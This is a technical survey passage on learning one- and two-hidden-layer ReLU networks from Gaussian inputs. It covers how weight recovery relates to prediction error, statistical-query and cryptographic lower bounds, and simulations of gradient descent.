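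A more basic objection is that nothing perturbs trained weights in this way. The model adds independent noise to every coordinate of every weight vector, whereas training adjusts all the weights together on the same data and may push several weight vectors toward the same direction. Some useful networks are also degenerate by design. For example, |x₁| is the sum of two ReLUs with exactly opposite weight vectors, and independent noise would make them no longer opposite. The learner can't add the noise itself, because it doesn't know the weights and its labels come from the unperturbed network.

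The objection seems logically right to me. Smoothed analysis proves that degenerate weights rarely stay degenerate under small random perturbations, but it doesn't show how often training produces nearly degenerate ones. Only measurements of trained networks can settle that. A different noise model can answer part of the objection. *Smoothed Analysis of Discrete Tensor Decomposition and Assemblies of Neurons* extends the method to discrete perturbations, for applications whose components come from a discrete set and so could not have received Gaussian noise.

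Even if we accept the perturbation, it helps only alongside other assumptions. In *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks*, Daniely, Srebro and Vardi (2023) add Gaussian noise to every weight and bias of a network chosen by an adversary, and require only accurate predictions. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, they prove that no efficient algorithm can achieve this for all networks with two hidden layers and a ReLU at the output, even on Gaussian inputs. With one hidden layer and a ReLU at the output, the problem is still hard if the inputs are independent zeros and ones with a little Gaussian noise added.

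## What recovering the weights implies about error on new inputs

If a learner has nearly the right weights, its predictions are nearly right at every input, whatever distribution the input comes from. But a network can make very accurate predictions on Gaussian inputs even with some of its weights wrong, and those errors may appear only when the input distribution changes.

### From accurate weights to accurate predictions

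Let f̂(x) = Σ âᵢσ(ŵᵢ·x) be the recovered ReLU network, with its units numbered to match the target's and each ŵᵢ of length 1. For a single unit, adding and subtracting aᵢσ(ŵᵢ·x) gives

âᵢσ(ŵᵢ·x) − aᵢσ(wᵢ·x) = (âᵢ − aᵢ)σ(ŵᵢ·x) + aᵢ(σ(ŵᵢ·x) − σ(wᵢ·x)).

A ReLU's output never exceeds the absolute value of its input, so σ(ŵᵢ·x) is at most ‖x‖. Its slope never exceeds 1, so the last bracket is at most ‖ŵᵢ − wᵢ‖‖x‖ in absolute value. Adding up the units gives

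|f̂(x) − f(x)| ≤ ‖x‖ Σ (|âᵢ − aᵢ| + |aᵢ|‖ŵᵢ − wᵢ‖).

This argument doesn't use the Gaussian distribution, so the bound covers inputs unlike any in the training data, as long as the same target network determines their labels. The bound grows with the length of the input, but so does the output, since doubling x doubles f(x).

Suppose d = 100 and the network has ten perpendicular weight vectors with coefficients of 1. If every recovered vector and coefficient is off by 0.01, the twenty errors sum to 0.2. A typical input has length 10, so the output error on it is at most 0.2 × 10 = 2. This guarantee is weak because the output's standard deviation is only 1.85. Errors of 0.0001 would reduce the bound to 0.02.

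The average error over Gaussian inputs is much smaller than this worst case. The inputs x and −x are equally likely, and for any numbers s and t,

(σ(s) − σ(t))² + (σ(−s) − σ(−t))² ≤ (s − t)².

The mean square of σ(ŵᵢ·x) − σ(wᵢ·x) is therefore at most ‖ŵᵢ − wᵢ‖²/2. The root-mean-square error of the whole network is then at most the same sum without the factor ‖x‖, divided by √2. In the example this bound is 0.14, and if the units' errors are independent, the actual error is about 0.03.

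According to Lemma 2.5 of Ge and colleagues, perpendicular weight vectors known to within δ give coefficients accurate to within δ times the largest coefficient. Their proof supports only δ times the length of the whole coefficient vector, which can be √k times larger. Suppose the target has 100 perpendicular units with coefficients of 1, and one recovered vector tilts by 0.01 toward the sum of the other 99. Its estimated coefficient, the average of 2y(ŵᵢ·x), is then about 1.10, above the lemma's bound of 1.01. Fitting the coefficients by least squares avoids this problem for prediction. With exact averages, the fitted coefficients predict at least as well as the true ones would, so the prediction error is no larger than the errors in the directions alone would cause.

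### Does small error imply accurate weights?

Whether zero error implies that the learned directions match the target's depends on the activation. *A Local Convergence Theory for Mildly Over-Parameterized Two-Layer Neural Network* (Zhou, Ge and Jin, 2021) proves that if both networks use absolute-value activations and have non-negative coefficients, zero population risk implies that every learned direction matches one of the target's, up to sign. This does not hold for ReLUs, as the example of the three vectors at 120 degrees shows.

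A learner never reaches zero error, so it matters more whether nearly equal functions must have nearly equal weights. Berner, Elbrächter and Grohs (2019) study this property, which they call inverse stability, in *How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks*. It holds if, whenever two networks compute nearly equal functions, the second network's function can also be computed with weights close to the first network's. The distance between these weights and the first network's must be at most a constant times a power of the distance between the functions.

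The networks mentioned earlier, whose outputs shrink to zero while their weights grow without bound, show that the property fails if the distance is the largest difference in output. Berner and colleagues give a simple example:

nσ(nx₁) − nσ(nx₁ − x₂/n²).

The two terms almost cancel, and the output is never larger than |x₂|/n. At n = 10, rescaling the weight vectors to length 1 gives coefficients of about 100 and −100 on directions 0.001 radians apart. The terms could not cancel this way if the coefficients were all positive.

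Inverse stability holds again if the distance between two networks is the largest difference between their gradients. Berner and colleagues prove that the weights then differ by at most four times the square root of that distance, for networks with balanced weights and no parallel or opposite weight vectors. This measure is demanding because a wrong slope in a tiny region counts as much as the same wrong slope everywhere. A small average error on Gaussian inputs therefore gives very little information about it.

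### Learners that miss every weight

In *On the Connection Between Learning Two-Layer Neural Networks and Tensor Decomposition*, Mondelli and Montanari (2018) prove a partial converse for average error. All coefficients in their target network equal 1. The learner returns a network h of the same form, with R units and the same activation. We say h misses the weights if the inner product of each of its weight vectors with each true one is at most ε in absolute value.

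Their first theorem concerns separated isotropic weights. Each pair has an inner product of at most δ in absolute value, the weight vectors nearly add up to zero, and the matrix Σ wᵢwᵢᵀ is close to (k/d)I, so that the vectors cover all directions about equally. If the last two conditions hold exactly, then

E[(f(x) − h(x))²] ≥ (1 − c)·E₀, with c = 2ε(R/d)/(1 − δk/d),

where E₀ is the smallest mean squared error that any predictor of the form α + β‖x‖² can achieve. A learner that misses the weights therefore does hardly better than one that knows only the input's length.

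The bound follows from writing the squared error as a sum of tensor losses. The target's order-1 tensor is zero because the weights sum to zero, and its order-2 tensor is a multiple of the identity, so the part of its output below order 3 depends only on ‖x‖. For each order p ≥ 3, the inner product between the target's tensor and the learner's is Σ⟨wᵢ,ŵⱼ⟩ᵖ. This is at most ε·Σ⟨wᵢ,ŵⱼ⟩², which equals εRk/d because the weights are isotropic. The target's tensor has squared norm at least k(1 − δk/d). The squared distance between the two tensors is at least this squared norm minus twice the inner product, which gives the factor 1 − c.

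If the weights are only roughly isotropic, the theorem's bound includes a further subtracted term, which can make the bound vacuous. For d perpendicular weight vectors and the ReLU, this term is k/2, which exceeds the output's variance of 0.34k. The condition is needed because a learner can exploit the sum of the weight vectors when it isn't zero. Mondelli and Montanari give the extreme example of the activation σ(t) = t, for which a learner can predict perfectly by setting every weight vector to the average of the true ones.

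The input's length can also predict the output well. For example, the 101 unit vectors in 100 dimensions whose pairwise inner products are all −0.01 satisfy the conditions exactly. With these vectors as the weights and the ReLU as the activation, the output has a variance of 9.3. The best function of the form α + β‖x‖² has an error of only 1.14, so it explains 88 percent of the variance without any information about the weights. If the learner also has 101 units and ε = 0.1, the theorem guarantees an error of at least 0.9. This bound is close to 1.14, but such a learner might still explain about 90 percent of the variance.

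A second theorem covers centred random weights, with k growing more slowly than d²/(log d)² and ε shrinking to zero as the dimension grows. If σ̂₂ = 0 and R is at most a fixed multiple of k, the learner's error approaches the full variance of the output, so it predicts no better than a constant. If σ̂₂ ≠ 0, as for the ReLU, it predicts no better in the limit than the best quadratic function of x. The printed theorem takes a supremum over the learner's possible weights, which would bound the error only for the worst choice, but the outlined proof covers every choice. Randomness matters when k exceeds d^(3/2), because the isotropy argument can then no longer rule out that many small inner products, each about 1/√d, add up to a useful prediction.

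Both theorems show that a good predictor of this form must have at least one weight vector noticeably correlated with a true one. The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that learning the network requires accurate weights. The simulations support a closer link between prediction error and weight error than the theorems prove. Mondelli and Montanari trained networks with 50 inputs and 50, 350 or 2,500 hidden units on five million examples, using a tanh activation and nearly isotropic weights. Both errors increased with the number of hidden units.

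### Cubic activations between d^(3/2) and d² units

Mondelli and Montanari use the second theorem to show that if a certain tensor decomposition problem is hard, so is prediction. They conjecture that when there are more than about d^(3/2) random weight vectors, no polynomial-time algorithm given the tensor Σ wᵢ^⊗3 can find even one vector noticeably correlated with any of them. The evidence is that the best known methods work only up to about d^(3/2) vectors.

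Now let the activation be σ(t) = α₀ + α₁t + α₃t³. The order-3 tensor is then enough to compute the network's output at any x. Contracting the tensor with x in all three positions gives Σ(wᵢ·x)³. Summing its entries over two equal indices gives Σwᵢ, because every wᵢ has length 1, and this determines the linear part. One could therefore generate examples from the tensor, run an efficient learner on them, and find the hidden vectors, which would contradict the conjecture. So if the conjecture holds and k lies between d^(3/2) and d², a polynomial-time learner fails to recover the weights, and its error is close to the variance of the output. More data would not help, because the result holds even if the learner can compute exact averages.

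The theorem applies only to learners that return a network of the same form as the target. The version in the paper's abstract and in one of its remarks, which covers all polynomial-time algorithms, is false. The target is a cubic polynomial in the coordinates of x, so a learner can fit it by ordinary linear regression on all monomials of degree at most 3. At d = 100 there are 176,851 of these, and that many noiseless Gaussian examples determine the polynomial exactly. The learner then predicts perfectly at every input without finding any weight vector, so prediction is easy for this class of networks even if recovering the weights is intractable.

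### Two units merged into one

Even a learner that returns a ReLU network can predict well with the wrong weights if some of the true weight vectors are close together. Suppose the target is σ(w₁·x) + σ(w₂·x), with an angle θ between w₁ and w₂. The learner could replace both units with the single unit h(x) = σ((w₁ + w₂)·x), which points midway between them.

If w₁·x and w₂·x are both positive, h(x) equals f(x), and if both are negative, both functions are zero. An error occurs only when the signs differ, and it then equals the smaller of |w₁·x| and |w₂·x|. In the plane of the two weight vectors, these inputs fill two wedges of angle θ. An input at distance r from the origin and at angle α from the nearer edge of its wedge has an error of r sin α, where α runs from 0 to θ/2. The average of r² for a Gaussian in the plane is 2, so the mean squared error is

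(2/2π) · 4∫ sin²α dα = (θ − sin θ)/π ≈ θ³/(6π),

with the integral running from 0 to θ/2. At θ = 0.1 this is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, whereas the mean square of the output is about 2.

A single unit turned by an angle θ has a mean squared error of about θ²/2, or 0.005 at θ = 0.1, which is roughly 90 times that of the merged unit. The difference arises because the misaligned unit's output is off by an amount of order θ on half of all inputs, while the merged unit has errors of that size on only a fraction θ/π. Zhou and colleagues find the same scaling in the reverse situation, where two learned units lie on either side of one true unit and the activation is the absolute value. If each learned unit is at an angle δ from the true one, the mean squared error is of order δ³, compared with δ² for one misaligned unit.

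Merging is consistent with the theorems about missed weights. At θ = 0.1 the merged direction has an inner product of 0.999 with both true vectors, so it counts as a successful estimate of each.

Suppose the new inputs lie along the direction v that is perpendicular to w₁ + w₂ in the plane of the two weight vectors. For x = tv, the target outputs |t|sin(θ/2), because one of its two units is active whether t is positive or negative. The merged unit's input is zero, so it outputs 0 and its error equals the target's full output. The table compares the merged unit's mean squared error on ordinary Gaussian inputs with its mean squared error on inputs x = tv, where t is standard normal.

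| Angle θ, in radians | Gaussian inputs affected | Error on Gaussian inputs | Error on inputs along v | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16% | 0.0065 | 0.061 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 3.2% | 0.000053 | 0.0025 | 47 |
| 0.01 | 0.32% | 0.000000053 | 0.000025 | 470 |

The closer the weight vectors are, the less error merging them causes on the original distribution, and the larger the factor by which the shift multiplies that error. The absolute error stays small unless the new inputs also have large norms. If t has a standard deviation of 20 and θ = 0.1, the mean squared error is about 1, nearly 19,000 times its value on Gaussian inputs. If a learner had instead recovered both weight vectors to within 0.001, the pointwise bound would limit its error at t = 20 to 0.04, compared with an output of 1.

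Testing on more Gaussian inputs would hardly reveal the problem. If the labels have noise of variance 0.25, the merged network's population risk is 0.25005, and the target's is 0.25. Even with exact knowledge of both networks, it would take about 50,000 examples to determine with 95 percent reliability which one produced the labels. At θ = 0.01, it would take about 50 million. A learner that must recover the weights needs that many examples, whereas one that only predicts can merge the units, as the algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues may do.

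A guarantee of low error on Gaussian inputs doesn't extend to other inputs. Recovering the weights gives a stronger guarantee, because it bounds the error on any inputs labeled by the same target network. Neither guarantee applies if the relation between inputs and labels also changes.

### Why polynomially many examples were never the obstacle

For prediction, exhaustive search already needs only a polynomial number of examples, a property often emphasized in presenting recovery theorems. The earlier count for d = 100 and k = 10 allowed each weight only ten values, but the argument also works for real-valued weights. Suppose the labels are noiseless and the coefficients lie between 0 and 1. Rounding each of the 1,010 weights and coefficients to the nearest multiple of 0.00001 leaves at most about 200,000 values for each and about 10⁵³⁵⁴ candidate networks in all. The natural logarithm of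 that count is about 12,300.

One of the candidates is the rounded copy of the target. Its weight vectors are off by at most 0.00005 and its coefficients by at most 0.000005, so by the pointwise bound its error is at most 0.00055‖x‖. This is below 0.01 for any input the learner will realistically receive.

The learner tries every candidate and discards those that differ from any label by more than 0.01. The rounded copy survives. A candidate that is wrong by more than 0.01 on over 1 percent of inputs survives n independent examples with probability below 0.99ⁿ. With n = 1.25 million, that probability multiplied by the number of candidates is less than 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so almost certainly every remaining candidate is within 0.01 of the target on at least 99 percent of inputs. Bounding the mean squared error requires a further argument for the other 1 percent, but the number of examples remains polynomial.

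The search guarantees accurate predictions but does not guarantee recovery of the weights. A candidate that merges two units 0.002 radians apart would also survive the search, because its error would almost never reach 0.01.

Such a search would take far too long. The tensor algorithms avoid it but often need more examples. The number of examples in the bound of Janzamin and colleagues grows as kd³, which is 10 million here before including the factors for accuracy and conditioning. The network has only about a thousand parameters. Their advance, like that of Ge and colleagues, is in computation. Neither result was needed to show that a limited sample contains enough information to predict new labels.

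### Fresh and reused examples

The guarantees also differ in whether the learner reuses examples. In Corollary 2.4 of Ge and colleagues, stochastic gradient descent draws fresh examples at every step, so each step uses an unbiased estimate of the gradient of G, the objective averaged over the whole input distribution. The network has no fixed training set to memorize. The error on each new batch, measured before the update, is an unbiased estimate of the error on new inputs, so no generalization gap can arise. The finite-sample theorem of Zhou and colleagues for gradient descent also assumes fresh examples at every step.

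Training on fresh examples removes the gap between training and test error, but it doesn't ensure that the error is low. When Ge and colleagues minimized the ordinary squared error in simulations, they used fresh examples at every step, yet none of five runs reached zero error. Fresh batches also require a lot of data. With the batch size that their own objective needed, a thousand steps would use 262 million examples to find 2,500 hidden weights.

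Theorem 2.7 allows the learner to reuse one sample of N examples, so a gap between error on the sample and error on new inputs is possible. The learner chooses its weights after seeing the sample and might choose weights for which the sample is misleading. The proof therefore has to control the derivatives of the sampled objective at all relevant weights simultaneously, not just at one set fixed in advance.

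This argument controls the derivatives of G, which is not the prediction error, and shows that a minimum of the sampled objective lies near the true weights. Once the learner has estimated the coefficients, low prediction error follows from the pointwise bound. The proof never compares squared error on the training examples with squared error on new ones.

The proof relies on a general result that requires many more training examples than weights. For a model with p parameters, this result bounds the error in the sampled gradient by a multiple of √(p log N/N), provided N is at least a multiple of p log p. With d = 100 and 100 hidden units, p is 10,000 and p log p is about 92,000. The guarantee therefore cannot explain low error on new inputs in a network that has more weights than training examples.

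## Proofs that some networks cannot be learned efficiently

The 2026 algorithms of Diakonikolas and colleagues and of Zheng run in fully polynomial time with no condition on the weight vectors, but they require positive output coefficients. Negative coefficients let hidden units cancel one another. Several proofs use this cancellation to show that families of algorithms fail on some networks. Other proofs show that every efficient algorithm fails if a certain cryptographic problem is hard.

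### What a lower bound rules out

A lower bound on learning is a proof that every algorithm of a certain kind, if it runs within a stated time, fails on at least one target network in a class. The algorithm may still succeed on most networks in the class. The learner usually has enough data but too little time to use it. These bounds apply even to learners that may return any function they can evaluate efficiently, whereas the hardness result of Mondelli and Montanari applies only to learners that return a network of the target's form.

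Nobody can yet prove without assumptions that a class of small networks is too hard for every polynomial-time algorithm to learn. If P equalled NP, a learner could efficiently find a small network that fits its examples, so such a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. Researchers therefore either prove hardness for a restricted class of algorithms, or show that any efficient learning algorithm would solve a problem that cryptographers assume is hard.

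### Learners that use labels only through correlations

A correlational statistical query (CSQ) algorithm receives approximate averages instead of individual examples. Each query specifies a function q(x) with values between −1 and 1 and a tolerance τ, and the algorithm receives a number within τ of the average of y·q(x). A learner with real data can simulate a query by averaging y·q(x) over about 1/τ² examples, so a tolerance of 0.001 requires about a million examples. General statistical query (SQ) algorithms can also use averages that involve the label in other ways, such as the average of y²q(x).

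Moment methods are CSQ algorithms, because a Hermite moment is the average of the label times a polynomial of the input, and clipping the polynomial's extreme values keeps the query bounded. The method of Ge, Kuditipudi and colleagues for networks with several outputs is not a CSQ algorithm, because it multiplies two labels together.

Gradient descent on squared error also needs only correlational queries, as Goel, Gollakota and colleagues (2020), in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent*, point out. If h is the learner's current network and ∇ is the derivative with respect to its weights, the gradient of the population risk is

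2E[h(x)∇h(x)] − 2E[y∇h(x)].

The first term does not involve the labels, so a learner that knows the input distribution can compute it. Each entry of the second term is an average of the label times a function of the input. This holds whatever the size or shape of the learner's network, so a CSQ bound also covers very wide networks.

These theorems idealize gradient descent by allowing any error in the gradient up to the tolerance, including the least helpful one. Real sampling errors depend on the examples and can carry information about the target. Stochastic gradient descent processes individual examples, so it is not a statistical query algorithm. Goel and colleagues cite a proof that it can simulate every polynomial-time learner, so an unconditional lower bound for it would again imply P ≠ NP.

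### Networks whose low-order moments cancel

Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks*, place 2q ReLUs in a plane. The weight vectors are 180/q degrees apart, and the coefficients alternate between 1 and −1. For the ReLU, q has to be even. With q = 4, the network is

f(x) = |x₁| + |x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|/√2 − |x₁ − x₂|/√2.

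Each absolute value is the sum of two ReLUs, so the network has four weight vectors along the axes with coefficient 1 and four along the diagonals with coefficient −1. The table gives their contributions to Σ aᵢ⟨wᵢ,v⟩ᵖ for a unit vector v at angle α.

| Order p | Axes | Diagonals | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3/2 + cos(4α)/2 | −3/2 + cos(4α)/2 | cos 4α |

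A learner that estimates moments only up to order 3 gets the same answers as it would if every label were zero. But f has a mean square of 0.117, because it is the difference between |x₁| + |x₂| and its rotated copy from the earlier example.

The general argument uses symmetry. Rotating the plane by 180/q degrees swaps the positive and negative units and so reverses the sign of f. As a function of the angle α, f therefore contains only waves that repeat q, 3q, 5q, … times around the circle. A polynomial of degree below q contains only waves that repeat fewer than q times, so the average of its product with f is zero. The moments of order q need not vanish, as the table shows, although one lemma in the paper includes them. Correcting the lemma only lowers an exponent in the proof by one.

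Next, the proof places the plane in a random position in d dimensions, so learning the network requires finding the plane. Let c be the largest inner product between a unit vector in one plane and a unit vector in another. When the networks on the two planes are scaled to a mean square of 1, their correlation is at most c^q. For random planes in 10,000 dimensions, c is typically about 0.02, so the correlation is at most about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ for q = 4 and about 10⁻¹⁷ for q = 10.

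An oracle can therefore answer zero to every query. This answer is within the tolerance for nearly all planes, because no single function q(x) can correlate noticeably with many networks that barely correlate with one another. For networks with k hidden units, any CSQ algorithm that reaches a small constant error must make either a query with tolerance d^(−Ω(k)) or at least 2^(d^Ω(1)) queries, where Ω(k) means at least a constant times k. Simulating one query that precise takes d^Ω(k) examples.

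The algorithm in *A faster and simpler algorithm for learning shallow networks* (Chen and Narayanan, 2023) comes fairly close to this limit. It learns networks with coefficients of either sign, no biases and no condition on the weights in time (dkR/ε)^O(k²), where R bounds the sum of the coefficients' absolute values and ε is the root-mean-square error. It contracts the moment tensors of orders 2, 4, …, 2k² + 2 along a random direction, combines the resulting matrices to find a space of about k dimensions that nearly contains the important weight vectors, and searches that space exhaustively. The running time is polynomial for any fixed k, but a network with just ten hidden units requires moments up to order 202. Since this is a CSQ algorithm, the lower bound implies that its exponent must grow with k.

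### A family built from parities

Goel and colleagues independently found a different family. They choose s of the input coordinates and use 2ˢ hidden units, one for each pattern of signs on those coordinates. A unit's coefficient is the product of its signs. For s = 2, the network on coordinates 1 and 2 is

(|x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|)/√2.

Reversing the sign of x₂ reverses the sign of the output but doesn't affect the corresponding network for coordinates 1 and 3. Since x₂ and −x₂ are equally likely, the average product of the two networks is zero. The same argument works for any two different sets of s coordinates, and for any input distribution that stays the same when coordinates change sign.

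With 100 inputs and s = 8, there are about 186 billion such networks, each with 256 hidden units. If we scale them to a mean square of 1, a query can have a correlation above the tolerance τ with at most 1/τ² of them. If τ = 0.001, an answer of zero rules out at most a million networks, so a learner may need 186,000 queries. With s = 16, each network has 65,536 hidden units, and the learner may need 1.3 trillion queries. The general lower bound on the number of queries is d^Ω(log k), which is weaker than d^Ω(k) but still grows faster than any polynomial in d when k grows with d.

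For the ReLU, the construction requires s to be even, because for odd s ≥ 3 the units cancel and the network is zero everywhere. The paper's statement omits this condition, but its experiments meet it, using s = 8 for the ReLU and s = 7 for tanh.

### How squared labels get around these bounds

The CSQ bounds show a weakness of the algorithms more than a difficulty of these particular networks. Gradient descent on squared error never computes the average of y²(xxᵀ − I), but a learner that uses it in place of the average of y(xxᵀ − I) avoids the cancellation, because squaring y removes the alternating sign. For the planar networks, this average equals the mean square of f times the projection onto the hidden plane. It is zero in directions perpendicular to the plane and the same in every direction within it, where it is positive because f² is larger on longer inputs. The learner can therefore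 recover the plane from the eigenvectors, which leaves a two-dimensional problem. For the networks of Goel and colleagues, the same average reveals which coordinates matter.

Squaring the labels does not help if they are 1 or −1, because y² is then always 1. Any function of such a label has the form u + vy, so every statistical query (SQ) reduces to a correlational one. Goel and colleagues use this to prove a bound against all SQ algorithms for random ±1 labels whose average at each input is a bounded function, such as tanh, of the network's output.

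### Two hidden layers without noise

Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, prove a lower bound for all SQ algorithms when the labels are exact real numbers. They start from parities of random bits, which SQ algorithms need exponentially many queries to learn. The parity of a set of bits is 1 if an odd number of them equal 1, and 0 otherwise. A network with one hidden layer can compute a parity by adding up the bits and applying a zigzag function that is 0 at even numbers and 1 at odd ones.

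The sign of a Gaussian coordinate is a random bit, so a deeper network could first extract the signs and then compute their parity. But a ReLU network is continuous and can only approximate the jump from 0 to 1 with a steep ramp, which gives wrong bits near zero. Extra units detect inputs on the ramp and set the output to zero, except in a negligible fraction of cases. Daniely and Vardi introduced this technique with three hidden layers, and Chen and colleagues reduced it to two.

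A learner could use an algorithm for these networks to learn parities. Given a string of bits and its parity, the learner draws the absolute value of a Gaussian for each bit and gives it the sign that the bit indicates. This produces a Gaussian input, and the learner can calculate the network's output on it from the parity. So any statistical query (SQ) algorithm that reaches a sufficiently small inverse-polynomial error needs either more than polynomially many queries or a tolerance smaller than any inverse polynomial.

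Earlier work by Vempala and Wilmes had suggested that no such bound was possible. They found an SQ algorithm that makes few queries whenever any two functions in the class almost never take the same value. The new networks don't meet this condition because any two of them agree on a substantial share of inputs.

The SQ bound does not cover some efficient methods. For example, linear algebra modulo 2 finds a parity from slightly more than d noiseless examples. To cover all polynomial-time algorithms, Chen and colleagues replace parities with a problem called Learning with Rounding. The secret vector w and the inputs x have whole-number entries from 0 to q − 1, and the label is w·x modulo q, rounded to one of p coarser levels. With q = 16, p = 4, w = (3, 5) and x = (7, 4), w·x is 41, which is 9 modulo 16 and rounds to level 2 on a scale from 0 to 3. Without rounding, linear algebra would recover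 w.

The theorem assumes that no algorithm can distinguish such labels from random ones, even in quasi-polynomial time, which is slightly more than polynomial. As of 2022, cryptographers conjectured that this problem was as hard as worst-case problems on lattices and had based several proposed encryption schemes on it. But they could not derive its hardness from that of Learning with Errors, a better-studied problem, in the case the theorem requires, where q is polynomial and the number of examples is unlimited.

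Chen and colleagues cite an efficient algorithm that learns any ReLU network with one hidden layer by choosing inputs and observing the network's outputs. They prove that above some fixed depth, no efficient algorithm can learn every ReLU network, even by choosing the inputs, if either Learning with Errors or another standard cryptographic problem is hard.

### One hidden layer with biases and a little noise

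*On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Li, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) proves hardness for networks with a single hidden layer. The networks have biases and coefficients of both signs, and the labels contain independent Gaussian noise, which may be as small as any chosen inverse power of d. Even weak learning is hard in this setting, meaning that no efficient algorithm can beat the best constant prediction by an inverse-polynomial amount.

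The hard networks compute a rapid wave along one hidden direction w. Let φ be a triangle wave with period 1, and let the target be φ(γw·x), with frequency γ = 2√d. In 100 dimensions, the wave repeats 20 times for each unit of w·x. From w·x = −5 to 5, it repeats 200 times with two corners each time, so a network needs about 400 ReLUs to reproduce it, one for each corner, all with the same weight vector but different biases. The theorem requires slightly more than √(d log d) hidden units, up to a constant factor, because the range of w·x that the network covers must grow slowly with d so that the sample almost never contains an input outside it.

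A moment method gets almost no information from such a wave. If the wave continued forever, its low-order Hermite coefficients would be below 10⁻³⁴⁰⁰ for γ = 20. Squaring the labels exposed the hidden plane earlier, but it doesn't help here because it produces another wave of at least the same frequency.

To cover every algorithm, the proof uses the Continuous Learning with Errors problem. The input x is Gaussian, and the learner receives the fractional part of γw·x plus a little noise. It must distinguish these numbers from random ones independent of x. Applying φ to each number gives nearly the right label for the wave network. The remaining error is not Gaussian, but Li and colleagues add enough Gaussian noise to mask it. If the numbers were random, no learner could predict the new labels better than a constant does. A learner that beats the constant therefore solves Continuous Learning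 with Errors.

A polynomial-time solution would in turn give a quantum algorithm for a problem about lattices, the grids of points formed by all whole-number combinations of some basis vectors. The problem is to distinguish lattices with a very short nonzero vector from those whose shortest nonzero vector is longer by a polynomial factor. The best polynomial-time method Li and colleagues cited in 2024 was the LLL algorithm of 1982, which needs the factor to be exponential.

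Such assumptions can fail, and the evidence for these two assumptions is from 2022 and 2024. An efficient attack on either problem would leave the hardness result that depends on it unproven. The CSQ and SQ bounds would still hold, because they need no assumption.

The proof by Li and colleagues depends on the noise. When noise is exponentially small, methods based on LLL can learn a single unit with a cosine activation, so some similarly noise-sensitive method might learn ReLU networks from exact labels.

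### Easy, hard and open cases

The table combines these results with the positive theorems. "Easy" means that a polynomial-time algorithm predicts well on Gaussian inputs.

| Coefficient signs | Biases | Label noise | Hidden layers | Condition on weights | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | No | None or independent | 1 | None | Easy (Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2026; Zheng) |
| Either | Yes, bounded | None | 1 | Linearly independent and well-conditioned | Easy (Awasthi and colleagues) |
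| Either | No | None | 1 | None, but k fixed | Easy (Chen and Narayanan) |
| Either | No | None | 1 | None, k growing | Hard for CSQ algorithms; open in general |
| Either | Yes | None | 1 | None, k growing | Hard for CSQ algorithms; open in general |
| Either | Yes | Gaussian, inverse-polynomial | 1 | None | Hard if the lattice problem is hard (Li and colleagues) |
| Either | Yes | None | 2 | None | Hard for SQ algorithms, and for all if Learning with Rounding is hard (Chen and colleagues) |

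The positive and negative results are compatible because each hard construction violates a condition that the positive results assume. If the coefficients are positive, the second-order tensor Σ aᵢwᵢwᵢᵀ cannot be zero, since its diagonal entries add up to the sum of the coefficients. It also cannot be zero if the weight vectors are linearly independent, because the matrices wᵢwᵢᵀ are then linearly independent too. The hard constructions use linearly dependent weight vectors: the eight in the example above lie in a plane, and those of the wave network are all parallel.

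The wave network needs coefficients of both signs, since a positive combination of ReLUs is convex and cannot oscillate. It also needs biases, because without them doubling the input doubles the output, and the function is a straight line along every ray from the origin. The proof by Li and colleagues therefore does not extend to networks without biases. Whether a fully polynomial algorithm exists for those networks with coefficients of either sign was still open in October 2026. The CSQ bound implies that any such algorithm must use the labels for more than computing correlations.

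### What hardness implies about generalization

On a hard target, an efficient learner can fit its training examples and still predict badly. Goel and colleagues trained a network with 1,280 ReLUs and 20,481 parameters on 6,000 examples from one of their targets, which had 14 inputs and 256 hidden units. Gradient descent brought the training error close to zero, but the test error stayed high. The examples contained enough information to do better, since a learner given the construction could have tested all 3,003 ways to choose eight of the 14 coordinates.

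If the lattice assumption holds, then for every efficient learner there are some wave networks on which its error on new inputs is at least close to the variance of the labels, which is the error of always predicting the average label. If the learner also fits the training labels exactly, its generalization gap is at least about that large.

A small target network and Gaussian inputs are therefore not enough to explain why training generalizes. Any explanation also needs a property that excludes the hard targets, such as the positive coefficients or well-spread weights assumed in the theorems that guarantee learning. But the bounds concern the worst target in a class, so they don't show how common hard targets are. The targets that arise in practice may all be easy.

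Some of the hard cases depend on exact coefficients. If each coefficient of the eight-unit network had an independent error of 1 percent, the second-order moment would be roughly 0.01 instead of zero, and a CSQ algorithm could use it to find the hidden plane with polynomially many examples. Randomly perturbing the weights does not make deeper networks efficiently learnable in general, because the hardness result of Daniely, Srebro and Vardi already allows for such perturbations.

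## Gradient training in simulations and in theory

Practitioners train networks by running gradient descent on the squared error from random initial weights, rather than by decomposing tensors. On Gaussian inputs, that error is a sum of tensor-decomposition losses, so gradient descent could in principle find the weights that tensor decomposition finds. In simulations, it often fails when the student (the network being trained) has exactly as many hidden units as the target. It fails much less often when the student has a few extra units.

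### Three objectives on one target

Ge and colleagues ran their simulations on one of the easiest targets their theory covers. The target network has 50 inputs and 50 hidden units, its weight vectors are the coordinate axes, and every output coefficient is 1. The labels had no noise, and every training step used fresh examples.

| Objective | Examples per step | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, ReLU student | 256 | None of five runs reached the target |
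| Squared error, student with activation σ̂₂h₂ + σ̂₄h₄ | 8,192 | Reached the target's weights |
| The designed objective G | 262,144 | Reached the target's weights |

In the failed runs, the error had levelled off by 10,000 steps. Ge and colleagues then cut the step size by a factor of four every 5,000 steps until it fell below 10⁻⁹, which rules out random variation between batches as the cause of the remaining error. With G, the error in the weights rose and fell during training because the student approached a saddle point before settling at a minimum.

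The second objective keeps only the tensor losses of orders 2 and 4. Ge and colleagues conjectured that a weighted sum of these two losses has no false minima if the target's weights and coefficients are in general position, meaning they have no special arrangement. It is unclear whether anyone has since proved or refuted this.

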